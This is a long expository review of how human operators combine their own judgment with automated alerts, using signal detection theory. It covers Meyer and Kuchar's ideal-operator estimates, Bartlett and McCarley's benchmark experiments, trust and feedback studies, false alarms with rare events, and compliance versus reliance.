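If an operator has no evidence of their own, the likelihood ratio of x is always 1, so they should act whenever the threshold is below 1. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, derive the rule for this case directly from the alert's predictive value and the payoffs. With the aid in the example, β(alert) is 0.27 and β(silence) is 1.37, so the operator should follow the aid. If a miss were five times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds would be 0.11 and 0.55. Both are below 1, so the operator should act in every case, and the aid would be useless to them even though its alerts are informative. It could still help an operator who has independent evidence.

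### How much an alert can add

Meyer and Kuchar used this model to calculate the largest benefit an ideal operator could get from an aid. For each pair of sensitivities, they varied the aid's criterion, adjusted the operator's two cutoffs to match, and recorded the highest combined d'. An operator and an aid that each have d' = 1 reach a combined d' of at most 1.3, and unequal pairs gain much less. An aid with d' = 0.5 improves an operator with d' = 1 only to about 1.08, and an operator with d' = 1 improves an aid with d' = 2 only to about 2.06.

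The table converts these results to accuracy for a neutral aid, assuming that signals and noise are equally common and all errors are equally serious. The combined d' is in brackets. The last column shows the accuracy possible if the aid passed on its evidence in graded form. The last row is an additional calculation with the same formulas.

| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Better member alone | Yes-or-no alert | Graded evidence |
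|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.5% (1.08) | 71.2% (1.12) |
| 1 | 1 | 69.1% | 74.2% (1.30) | 76.0% (1.41) |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 84.8% (2.06) | 86.8% (2.24) |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 86.0% (2.16) | 86.8% (2.24) |

The gain is largest, at five percentage points, when the operator and the aid are equally sensitive. An operator half as sensitive as the aid adds less than one point, which may be too little to justify the operator's salary if detection is the only reason for having one.

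A yes-or-no alert loses information about the strength of the evidence behind it. For a neutral aid with d' = 1, every alert multiplies the odds of a signal by 2.2, although a reading just above the cutoff should leave the odds almost unchanged and a reading of 2 should multiply them by 7.4. The operator has to treat both alerts alike, and so gives too much weight to the weak one and too little to the strong one.

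This loss matters most when the aid is the better detector. In the third row of the table, graded evidence would raise accuracy by 2.7 points over the aid alone, but a yes-or-no alert can raise it by only 0.7 points. In the last row, the sensitivities are reversed and the loss is much smaller, because the operator is now the better detector and keeps all of their own evidence. This agrees with Papastavrou and Athans's numerical finding that, for normal distributions, the better detector should decide last.

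Meyer and Kuchar also fitted a formula to their results so that designers can estimate the maximum without repeating the calculation. With dH for the operator's sensitivity and dA for the aid's, it is

d' = √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA).

The first two terms are the formula for combining graded evidence, and the third subtracts what is lost through the yes-or-no format. The full formula accounts for 99.7% of the variance in their computed values, but it has no derivation, and some of its errors are as large as the benefits being estimated. For an operator with d' = 1 and an aid with d' = 0.5, it gives 1.05 instead of 1.08, which misses more than a third of the gain. It also treats the operator and the aid as interchangeable, so it gives 2.10 for both of the last two rows of the table. If the aid's d' is less than 0.3 times the operator's, the formula predicts that the pair will do worse than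 the operator alone, which is impossible for an ideal operator, who can always ignore the aid.

According to the supplement, the approximation assumes that the aid's own criterion maximises aided performance. When signals and noise are equally common, two members with d' = 1 reach 1.30 if the aid is neutral, but 1.19 if its criterion is one unit stricter. Designers who take the criterion from a regulation or a manufacturer's default should therefore use the full formulas.

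### Too much weight and too little

An operator can respond to alerts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Meyer and Kuchar measure this by dividing the operator's actual shift between the two log-thresholds by the ideal shift. An operator with a ratio of 0 ignores the aid, one with a ratio of 1 gives it the ideal weight, and one with a very high ratio copies it. The table shows the accuracy of an operator with d' = 1 at several ratios, under the same conditions as before.

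| Aid's d' | Ignores the aid | Half the ideal weight | Ideal weight | Twice the ideal weight | Copies the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 84.1% |

The danger with the weak aid is giving it too much weight. An operator who gives it slightly more than twice the ideal weight does worse than one with no aid, and an operator who copies it loses nine points. Giving it too little weight only wastes a small benefit.

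Giving the strong aid too little weight is the more serious error. An operator who gives it half the ideal weight is right in 82.3% of cases, compared with 84.1% for the aid alone. This operator is much more accurate than without the aid and may reasonably feel that the arrangement works well, but the organisation would make fewer errors by using the aid alone. The operator has to give the aid about 70% of the ideal weight just to match its accuracy. With an aid of d' = 3, an ideal operator with d' = 1 would improve on the aid's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, while one who gave the aid half the ideal weight would lower it by 1.8 points.

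When the operator and the aid are equally sensitive, the pair does at least as well as either would alone, whatever weight the operator gives the aid, from ignoring it to copying it blindly. Pairs whose sensitivities are far apart have the least to gain from combining their judgments, and Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should take most care to prevent over- and undertrust in these pairs.

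An aid whose alerts are random can lower the operator's accuracy. If the operator treats it as a detector with d' = 1, accuracy falls from 69.1% to 64.2%, because the alerts shift the operator's criterion in ways unrelated to the true state.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make the same point more generally, without assuming normal distributions or yes-or-no aids. They divide the effect of assistance into two parts. The first is the marginal value of the information, which is how much an ideal user would gain from it beyond what the user already knows. This is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore the information. The second is a behavioural penalty for using the information imperfectly, and assistance does harm when this penalty is larger than the marginal value. In the first row of the table, the aid has a marginal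 value of 1.4 points, and an operator who gives it twice the ideal weight incurs a penalty of 1.1 points.

### What the estimates assume

Meyer and Kuchar base their figures on six assumptions:

1. The operator and the overall system have the same payoffs.
2. The costs and benefits of each outcome for the operator do not depend on what the aid reported.
3. The operator's evidence follows normal distributions with equal variance, and an alert does not change them.
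4. Events occur independently over time.
5. The operator's information and the aid's are uncorrelated once the true state is known.
6. Decisions are yes-or-no categorisations.

Assuming that the information is uncorrelated probably makes the estimates too high, and the effect can be large. Two members with d' = 1 are right in 74.2% of cases if their evidence is independent. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 71.2%, which removes nearly 60% of the benefit of combining them, even if the operator knows about the correlation and adjusts both cutoffs to allow for it.

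A weak aid can lose all of its value, just as the weaker of two graded sources can. If the operator has d' = 1, the aid has d' = 0.5, and the correlation is again 0.5, the aid is right in 60% of cases when tested alone. Yet once the operator's own evidence is known, an alert is as likely in noise as in a signal, so the ideal operator ignores it. An operator who uses the cutoffs for independent evidence is right in 68.0% of cases, compared with 69.1% without the aid. Amin and colleagues show more generally that when people treat overlapping information as independent, an accurate enough aid can still help them, but a weak one may make their decisions worse.

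The ideal operator in these calculations knows the correlation, which is seldom realistic. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses decision makers who are unsure how their errors relate to those of an AI system. If the errors may be positively correlated, the decision maker can safely use less of the information the system adds. Negative correlation is more favourable because a joint rule can then guarantee at least the expected payoff of the best rule for the human alone.

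The two assumptions about payoffs can also make the estimates higher than what an organisation will get. Suppose that in Meyer and Kuchar's example the operator's employer punishes a miss twice as severely if there was an alert. The operator's best cutoff after an alert then falls from −1.321 to −2.014, and the operator goes along with 94% of false alerts instead of 79%. This policy is best for the operator, but the organisation loses more from it than it gains. Under the model, the operator would count as overtrusting the aid, even though the operator may have judged its accuracy perfectly.

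The remaining assumptions have less predictable effects. The estimates would be too low if alerts made an operator examine the evidence more carefully, as Papastavrou and Lehto's small experiment suggested, and too high if frequent alerts left less time for each case. When faults come in runs, an operator can learn something from the previous case, which may make the next alert either redundant or easier to interpret. The yes-or-no model also leaves out the option of waiting for another reading, so an alert that prompts a second look may be worth more than the calculation indicates. Meyer and Kuchar caution that an aid may also reduce the effort of monitoring or help people keep track of the wider situation, and neither benefit is included in the combined d'.

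The ideal also requires knowledge that operators may not have. Douer and Meyer describe it as a best case in which people are perfectly rational and know the properties of the system. Manufacturers can measure an aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, which Botzer and colleagues call its diagnostic values. These rates stay the same as long as the aid and the distributions of signal and noise do. But the operator needs the predictive value to set a criterion, and this changes with the base rate. An operator who knows only the diagnostic values must therefore estimate how common signals are and carry out the Bayesian calculation, at least approximately, to give the alert its proper weight.

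## Experiments that compare people with the ideal

When the base rate or the payoffs change, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this sluggish beta, and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from laboratory experiments, industrial inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. An alert changes the odds of a signal just as a new base rate does, so one would expect people to underreact to alerts too, and they did in most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review.

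In Ingleby's 1974 experiments, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. They shifted their criterion depending on the cue, but clearly by less than the ideal amount, except when the cue was highly valid. In that condition, they seemed to attend less to the sound and more to the cue, although the sound alone was still the better evidence.

Murrell (1977) asked people to find a longer line among sixteen lines arranged in four groups. Some cues indicated only that a longer line might be present, while others also pointed to one of the groups. People responded to the cues less than they should have, and only the location cues helped them. A location cue changes the odds that a longer line is present, but it also directs people where to look, so its benefit doesn't show that they used the odds well.

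Two studies from 2001, one by Maltz and Meyer and one by Meyer alone, used a simulated production task. Participants had a continuous reading and a red or green warning light to help them decide whether to produce. They gave more weight to more accurate warnings, but generally less weight than was ideal. Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) found the same when people used cues to help them classify items on a screen as intact or faulty. Making the items harder to see did not change how strongly people responded to the cues.

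The 2001 studies also included warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. Participants kept responding to these warnings, although the ideal response was to ignore them. This error and sluggish beta could have the same cause, even though they seem like opposites. If people give every aid a moderate weight and adjust it only partly for accuracy, they will trust a worthless aid too much and a good one too little. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because when the ideal weight is zero, following the aid at all counts as overtrust.

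### Seven benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce a difference between the criterion after an alert and the criterion after silence. Such a difference therefore does not prove that the operator uses two criteria. The sluggish-criterion account is also little help to a designer who wants to know how well an aid will work, because it predicts that operators will shift their criterion too little but not by how much.

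Bartlett and McCarley therefore compared people with seven rules that make exact predictions from only the participant's unaided performance and the known properties of the aid. Three have appeared already: the optimal weighting of two graded sources, the ideal pair of criteria for a yes-or-no aid, and the "either" rule. A fourth, uniform weighting, adds two graded sources regardless of which is better, giving a combined d' of (d₁ + d₂)/√2.

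The other three rules are cruder:

- **Best decides.** The operator knows which of the two is the better detector and always follows that one. The combined d' is simply the higher of the two.
- **Coin flip.** If the operator and the aid agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, the operator picks one of the two answers at random.
- **Probability matching.** The operator again settles disagreements at random, but sides with the aid as often as the aid is right. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, the operator gives way in 93% of disagreements.

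Bahrami and colleagues used the best-decides and coin-flip rules to study pairs of people. Probability matching comes from research on repeated choices. In these studies, people often choose an option about as frequently as it pays off, although they would win more by always choosing the one most likely to pay off.

Under the coin-flip rule, the combined hit rate is the average of the two members' hit rates. Under probability matching, it is a weighted average,

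H = R × H(aid) + (1 − R) × H(operator),

where R is the share of cases in which the aid is right. False alarm rates follow the same formulas. Because both rules only average the two detectors, the pair can never be more accurate than its better member.

### The orange and blue dots

Participants in the three experiments saw square images of random orange and blue dots and had to decide which colour was more common. The computer gave each dot the dominant colour with a probability of 52%. The instructions presented the task as sorting samples of a fictional mineral. For the analysis, Bartlett and McCarley treated orange images as signals and blue ones as noise.

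The aid had a d' of 3 and a neutral criterion, so it was right 93% of the time. Participants learned this figure at the start and received feedback after every trial. On aided trials, they saw the aid's answer for a second before the image appeared, and could disagree with it. After practising with and without the aid, each person completed 100 trials with it and 100 without. Half the participants began with the aided trials.

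In Experiment 1, the aid gave 40 participants a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". The 37 new participants in Experiment 2 received only the colour. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 1 with 36 new participants, who gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five people who could barely do the task unaided, but including them did not change the pattern of results.

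The aid raised d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The table compares participants' aided sensitivity with each benchmark. The second column gives the prediction for an operator with d' = 2, which is close to the participants' unaided sensitivity. The other columns show how far participants' aided sensitivity was above or below the predictions calculated from their own unaided results.

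| Benchmark | Prediction for an operator with d' = 2 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | −1.06 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | −0.97 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.92 |
| Ideal pair of criteria | 3.27 | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.66 | −0.69 |
| "Either" rule | 3.09 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Best decides | 3.00 | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
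| Probability matching | 2.91 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.31 | +0.27 |

Participants clearly outperformed only the coin-flip strategy. Their performance was closest to that of probability matching, though the pooled data suggest they did slightly worse. They were right on about 84% of trials alone and 90% with the aid. Most would have done better by copying the aid every time. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy, so ignorance of it can't explain this.

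The graded evidence seems to have made no difference. The gain in Experiment 1 was 0.07 smaller than in Experiment 2, where participants saw only a colour. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that people ignored the numbers, perhaps to save effort, but the data don't quite establish this. For an operator with d' = 2, the full theoretical benefit of graded over yes-or-no evidence is 0.34. The 95% interval for the observed benefit runs from −0.41 to 0.27, which rules out the full benefit but not half of it.

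Participants would have found it difficult to use the aid's numbers perfectly, because they would have needed to know the statistical properties of their own impressions and of the aid's evidence. But precise weights hardly matter, as the small difference between the first two rows of the table shows. Participants could have made some use of the numbers even with a rough policy of following the aid when its number was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes.

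In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested whether a clearer format would help people use an aid. Their experiments, also described in Bartlett's *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), presented the aid's evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, words, or words combined with a spatial display. People used the aid inefficiently in every format. Other researchers have found benefits from graded alarms, including in tasks that divide people's attention, so the finding may not extend beyond tasks like the one Bartlett and McCarley used.

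The points in Experiment 3 had little effect either. The gain was 0.10 larger than in Experiment 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone still received the same ten Australian dollars, and Bartlett and McCarley leave open whether stronger incentives would work.

### The right number of errors, but the wrong kind

Participants were about as sensitive as probability matchers, but their criteria shifted much less with the aid's answer. A probability matcher who gives way in 93% of disagreements would almost always repeat the aid's answer, so the two criteria would be very far apart. The participants' average criterion was −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and +0.60 after it answered "blue". The ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19, and probability matching would have produced values near −2 and +2. The participants' shift was therefore about half the ideal and less than a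 third of the shift expected from probability matching.

An operator can overrule the aid when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Such different behaviour can lead to similar sensitivity because fewer errors of one kind can offset more of the other. In 1,000 cases, this aid is wrong about 67 times. An operator with d' = 2 who uses probability matching overrules a correct answer about 10 times and follows a wrong one about 63 times, for a total of about 73 errors. With the participants' average criteria, the same operator overrules a correct answer about 54 times and follows a wrong one 22 times, for a total of about 76.

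An ideal operator would make about 10 errors of the first kind and 42 of the second. With their criteria, the participants therefore catch more of the aid's mistakes than an ideal operator would, but they also reject too many of its correct answers.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can still use probability matching to roughly predict aided sensitivity. That may work for similar tasks, but probability matching would be a poor guide to how often operators will follow a false alert.

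### Better aids, harder tasks

An experiment with one aid, which was right 93% of the time, leaves open whether people use all aids this badly. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the 60% aid did not, but people used the 60% aid most efficiently relative to the ideal.

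Bartlett explains that people can be highly efficient with a very poor aid only because the best strategy is to ignore it. An operator with d' = 2 loses about half a percentage point of accuracy by ignoring a neutral aid that is right 60% of the time, but more than twelve points by ignoring one that is right 96% of the time. High efficiency with a weak aid therefore doesn't show that people have judged the aid well.

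*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Each of the 127 participants worked with one combination of the two. The benchmark was the ideal pair of criteria, calculated from formulas in the study's online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Participants performed below the ideal in every condition, with substantial losses in accuracy, and they fell furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

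The effect of difficulty is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consult an aid when they need help. *Leaving money on the table* attributes the pattern to people not relying more on the aid as it improves or as the task becomes harder. This lowers performance because, under the ideal rule, a less sensitive operator should move the cutoff further than a more sensitive one.

Suppose that operators always move their criterion by the distance measured in the dot experiments, using the same 93% aid. An operator with d' = 2 is then right in about 92% of cases, compared with a possible 95%. An operator with d' = 1 is right in about 83%, compared with a possible 93%. The same shift therefore lowers accuracy by two or three percentage points in the easier task and by ten in the harder one. Real operators may adjust somewhat, but the example shows that a small misjudgement can produce large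 losses in difficult tasks.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) used a more realistic task. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, with and without a yes-or-no aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied the timing of the aid's message, the certainty of the target and how often a knife was present. In all three, aided performance was closest to the coin flip, the least efficient of the benchmarks, and well below what people had achieved in the abstract task.

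*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports a similar result for people comparing faces, whose performance was also closest to that of the least efficient models tested. Inefficient use of aids is therefore not limited to tasks with coloured dots. The benchmark that people match varies from task to task, which is a reason not to treat either probability matching or the coin flip as a law of behaviour.

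### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

One possible explanation for disuse is that people overrate themselves or underrate the aid. In one version, operators follow an aid when they trust it more than themselves, and otherwise do the task alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this idea with 80 students in a simulated quality-control task. The students judged from the lengths of bars whether each product was intact or faulty, and half of the products were faulty.

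Half of the students used a strong aid that had a d' of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time. The other half used a weak aid that had a d' of 1.05 and was right 70% of the time. Working alone, the students had an average d' of about 1.8, so the strong aid was clearly better than they were and the weak aid clearly worse. All of them did 60 trials without the aid, practised with it, and then did 200 main trials with it. Everyone received feedback during practice, but only half received it in the main trials.

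Students with the strong aid reached a d' of 2.5 with feedback and 2.0 without it. Students with the weak aid reached 1.6 in either case, which was worse than their performance without an aid. Feedback made students follow both aids more closely, but only those with the strong aid benefited.

The ratings fit the trust explanation only in part. On a five-point scale, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.5 and their trust in the strong aid at 3.4, although the aid was a much better detector than they were. They rated their trust in the weak aid at only 2.5, yet they still followed it to some extent. Self-confidence did not predict how they used either aid.

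Trust had a correlation of 0.31 with reliance, the tendency to let a product pass when the aid gave no alert, and a similar correlation with aided sensitivity. But these figures combine students who used different aids. The strong aid produced more trust, more reliance and better performance, so some correlation would appear even if trust had no influence on what people did. Feedback also changed behaviour without changing trust ratings, which suggests people can learn to use an aid better without reporting that they trust it more.

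Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people think of the aid as a teammate. Someone assigned a task may feel obliged to contribute, even if the aid is better at it, and to use an aid that is supposed to help. This would explain why people underuse good aids and overuse poor ones. The explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment did not vary or measure how people understood their role.

Feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants in the dot experiments received it on every trial and still used the aid poorly. Wiczorek and Meyer's students had more trials in which to learn, and their points counted as tickets in a cash lottery. Either difference could matter, but neither study isolates its effect.

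Their claim that students should have ignored the weak aid because it could not increase the students' sensitivity also needs correction. Under the ideal rule, an aid with d' = 1.05 would raise an operator with d' = 1.8 to almost 2.0 if their errors are independent. The students did not give the aid far too much weight either. The ideal distance between their cutoffs was about 0.9, and the measured distance was 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it. If the students were using two criteria, shifts of that size should have improved their performance, but it fell.

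### A sluggish criterion or a switch between sources

One explanation for such losses is that people don't combine the aid's answer with their own evidence on every trial. They may copy the aid on some trials and ignore it on others. When a researcher averages over trials, this switching looks like a modest criterion shift, although people never use an intermediate criterion.

The two accounts differ in when people overrule the aid. An operator with a sluggish criterion overrules it when their own evidence is strong, which is a sensible time to do so. An operator who switches at random is equally likely to overrule it whether their evidence is weak or strong. Random switching therefore wastes more information for the same amount of agreement with the aid.

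Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts to their dot experiments, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and by convention a difference of three to seven points is considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model. The sluggish criterion scored 2375 and the switching model 2374, a difference too small to favour either. The "best decides" rule, at 2652, and the "either" rule, at 4120, scored much worse.

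They preferred the sluggish criterion as the more plausible explanation. The switching model fit the data only if people differed as widely as possible, with rates of deferring to the machine spread evenly between never and always. The criterion model required only that people share a tendency to shift their criterion too little, which agrees with findings of sluggish beta in other tasks. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their analysis shows only that the average shift was too small. People may well differ a great deal in how readily they defer to a machine.

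Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the accounts in two experiments. Participants used numerical readings to decide between signal and noise, and the task was easier for some groups because the average readings for the two were further apart. The researchers compared the criterion model, a model in which people defer to the aid on some trials, and a mixture in which people choose at random between these two strategies on each trial. The mixture fitted best. Some of its advantage may come from its flexibility, since it contains both simpler models as special cases, but the result is evidence against a sluggish criterion as the whole explanation.

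In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) gave people a reliable but imperfect aid for quick judgements of length. They used response times to infer whether people consulted the aid and the lengths together or one after the other, and whether they stopped after the first. People appeared to consult one source and stop. Over the whole session, however, their answers depended on both sources, so they were probably alternating. Neither incentives nor early experience of the aid's failures changed this. Time pressure may have encouraged people to stop early, so the result is weaker evidence about decisions made without it.

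Wiczorek and Meyer's averages allow a rough comparison of the two accounts. Both calculations in the table start from the measured distance between the students' criteria after an alert and after no alert, and assume an unaided d' of 1.79, a neutral criterion and independent errors. The fourth column gives the d' the students would have reached if they had really used two criteria that far apart. The fifth gives the d' they would have reached if they had copied the aid just often enough to produce the same apparent distance and otherwise judged on their own.

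| Aid and feedback | Distance between criteria | Observed d' | Predicted d', two criteria | Predicted d', switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with feedback | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Strong, no feedback | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Weak, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weak, no feedback | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The switching prediction is closer in all four groups, and it explains how the weak aid could make people worse even if they didn't give it too much weight. Copying a weak aid on about a fifth of trials, and ignoring it on the rest, is enough to reduce d' from 1.8 to 1.6. The figures are not decisive, because group averages hide differences between people, and the students may have become less sensitive during the long aided block, which always came last. Either would make the two-criteria prediction too high.

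The results of the dot experiments fall between the predictions of the two accounts. With the criteria measured in those experiments, an operator with d' = 2 would be right in 92% of cases by using two criteria and in 87% by switching. The participants were right in about 90%, roughly as expected if they sometimes weighed the aid's answer and sometimes just accepted or ignored it.

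## Warnings of rare events

Signals made up about half of the cases in many of the experiments described so far. Collisions, fires and engine failures are far rarer. An aid that does very well in a balanced experiment will give mostly false alerts when it monitors events like these, and operators must decide whether to interrupt their other work for an alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that an aid detects 95% of signals and gives false alarms in 5% of noise cases, which makes its d' about 3.3. If one case in a thousand is a signal, the predictive value of an alert is

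P(signal | alert) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.019.

If an aid detects 95% of signals and gives false alarms in 5% of noise cases, fewer than 2% of its alerts are true when one case in 1,000 is a signal. In 100,000 cases, it detects 95 of the 100 signals but also gives 4,995 false alarms, because there are so many noise cases. An alert is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a signal by 19, but that only raises them from 1:999 to about 1:53. With the same aid, 95% of alerts would be true if half of all cases were signals, 68% if one in ten were, and 16% if one in a hundred were.

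A stricter criterion reduces the false alarms but adds misses. The table shows what this aid would do in 100,000 cases at four settings.

| Aid's criterion | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 99,900) | Alerts that are true | Silent cases that contain a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.6 | 25,900 | 0.4% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 | 74 | 408 | 15% | 1 in 3,800 |
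| 1.65 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

The aid has to miss half of the signals for half of its alerts to be true. To detect 95% of signals and keep half of its alerts true, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.1% and a d' of about 4.75.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an imminent crash. Cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for particular types of crash, such as rear-end collisions, had made sensitive warnings possible. But collisions are so rare that even a good system's alarms would seldom precede one, and experience with other technologies suggested that drivers would dislike false alarms.

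Drivers may not regard all of these alerts as equally false. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which seem random and which the driver cannot interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. A count of false alarms includes both kinds, although the driver can see what triggered an unnecessary alarm.

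### When a slow response is rational

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how quickly people respond to alerts of different predictive value. Participants did a background tracking task while an automated detector gave warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings, so the two tasks competed for attention.

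When the predictive value was high, participants responded quickly. At middle to low values, their response times fell into a fast group and a slow group, with few in between. At low values, most responses were slow. Getty and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary and judged these strategies essentially optimal for its payoffs.

A slow response can be the best one when few alerts are true. Suppose that a fast response to a true alert earns 10 points, and that leaving the tracking task at once loses 2 points whether or not the alert is true. If p is the predictive value, responding at once gains an average of 10p − 2 points. That is 7 points when p is 90%, half a point when p is 25%, and −1.8 points when p is 2%. The operator should therefore respond at once if p is above 20%, and otherwise wait for a convenient moment.

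This calculation never favours a response of medium speed. When p is close to 20%, however, responding at once and waiting are worth almost the same, so small differences in how people estimate p could lead them to opposite choices. This may be why the response times were bimodal. People also lose very little by choosing wrongly near the threshold, which may help explain why these participants came so close to the optimum when people in other experiments show sluggish beta.

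Waiting to respond to an alert can help if the evidence improves with time. On Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit display, the aircraft kept moving after an alert, so pilots who responded later could judge more accurately whether a conflict was developing.

Waiting to respond to an alert makes sense only if its predictive value is below a threshold set by the payoffs. If a fast response to a real event does a thousand times as much good as an interruption does harm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the operator should respond at once even to alerts that are false 98% of the time. An operator whose supervisor mainly notices neglected routine work may set a much higher threshold than the organisation wants. The operator will then also respond slowly to the rare true alert, because it looks the same as the false ones.

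The rule predicts that people will respond to nearly every alert if they lose little enough by checking. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students keep a mouse pointer inside a moving box, which earned three units of simulated minerals per second. An aid sounded a tone when it classified a cart in a hidden window as full. Students who switched windows and confirmed that the cart was full earned another 100 units. The four versions of the aid had the same d' of about 2.3, but their criteria ranged from strict, with 67% hits and 3% false alarms, to liberal, with 91% hits and 15% false alarms.

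The students responded to about 97% of the alerts, and neither this rate nor their speed depended on the version. Zuniga and colleagues first describe the students as indifferent to how the aid behaved, but also suggest that they responded this way because checking lost them little. The payoffs support the second explanation. A two-second check loses about 6 units of tracking, so it is worthwhile whenever the predictive value is above 6%. In every version, the alerts were right more often than not, so a student who understood the aid perfectly would also have checked every one.

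### Compliance and reliance

In 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alert, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. (Zuniga and colleagues swap the two terms.) A rational operator's compliance should depend on the predictive value of an alert, and their reliance on the probability that silence is correct.

A more liberal criterion makes the aid's alerts less trustworthy and its silence more trustworthy, as the table above shows. It should therefore weaken compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and strengthen reliance. A stricter criterion should do the opposite. When events are rare, silence is almost always correct at any setting, but the difference between one miss in 19,000 silent cases and one in 2,000 still matters if a miss would be disastrous.

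Researchers disagree about whether compliance and reliance are independent. If they are, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a target while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went outside its safe range in half of the trials. One group worked without an aid and another had a perfect aid. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid detected all 40 failures but gave false alarms in 32 of 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

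As expected, students with the miss-prone aid tracked less well than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge, but they responded just as quickly to alerts, in about 0.4 seconds. Students with the aid that gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, nearly twice as long as the unaided group took to notice a failure.

The false alarms also affected behaviour when this aid was silent. The aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But when there was no alert, they tracked clearly worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance.

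Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may disrupt other work by attracting attention. False alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the aid as unreliable in general. Or people may look at the gauge during silence to prepare for the next alert. This third possibility would weaken the evidence for non-independence, because someone who does this may still trust the silence completely. Dixon and colleagues doubt it because these students were slower to respond after an alert, but that could also mean that they checked more carefully. Each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot rule out a single underlying kind of trust.

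The asymmetry also appears with aids that produce both false alarms and misses, and when people receive feedback after every trial. Feedback should make misses as obvious as false alarms, so the asymmetry probably doesn't arise only because people fail to notice misses.

More recent evidence favours independence. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) reports a meta-analysis in which people complied more as the predictive value of alerts rose and relied more as silence became more trustworthy, checking the aid less often in both cases. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people used an aid while doing a tracking task and looking for threats in images. With feedback on each trial, they adapted their responses to alerts and to silence independently, moving towards the theoretical optimum over time. The two kinds of dependence may thus be separable when people can learn how trustworthy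 each message is, even if a high rate of false alarms sometimes damages both.

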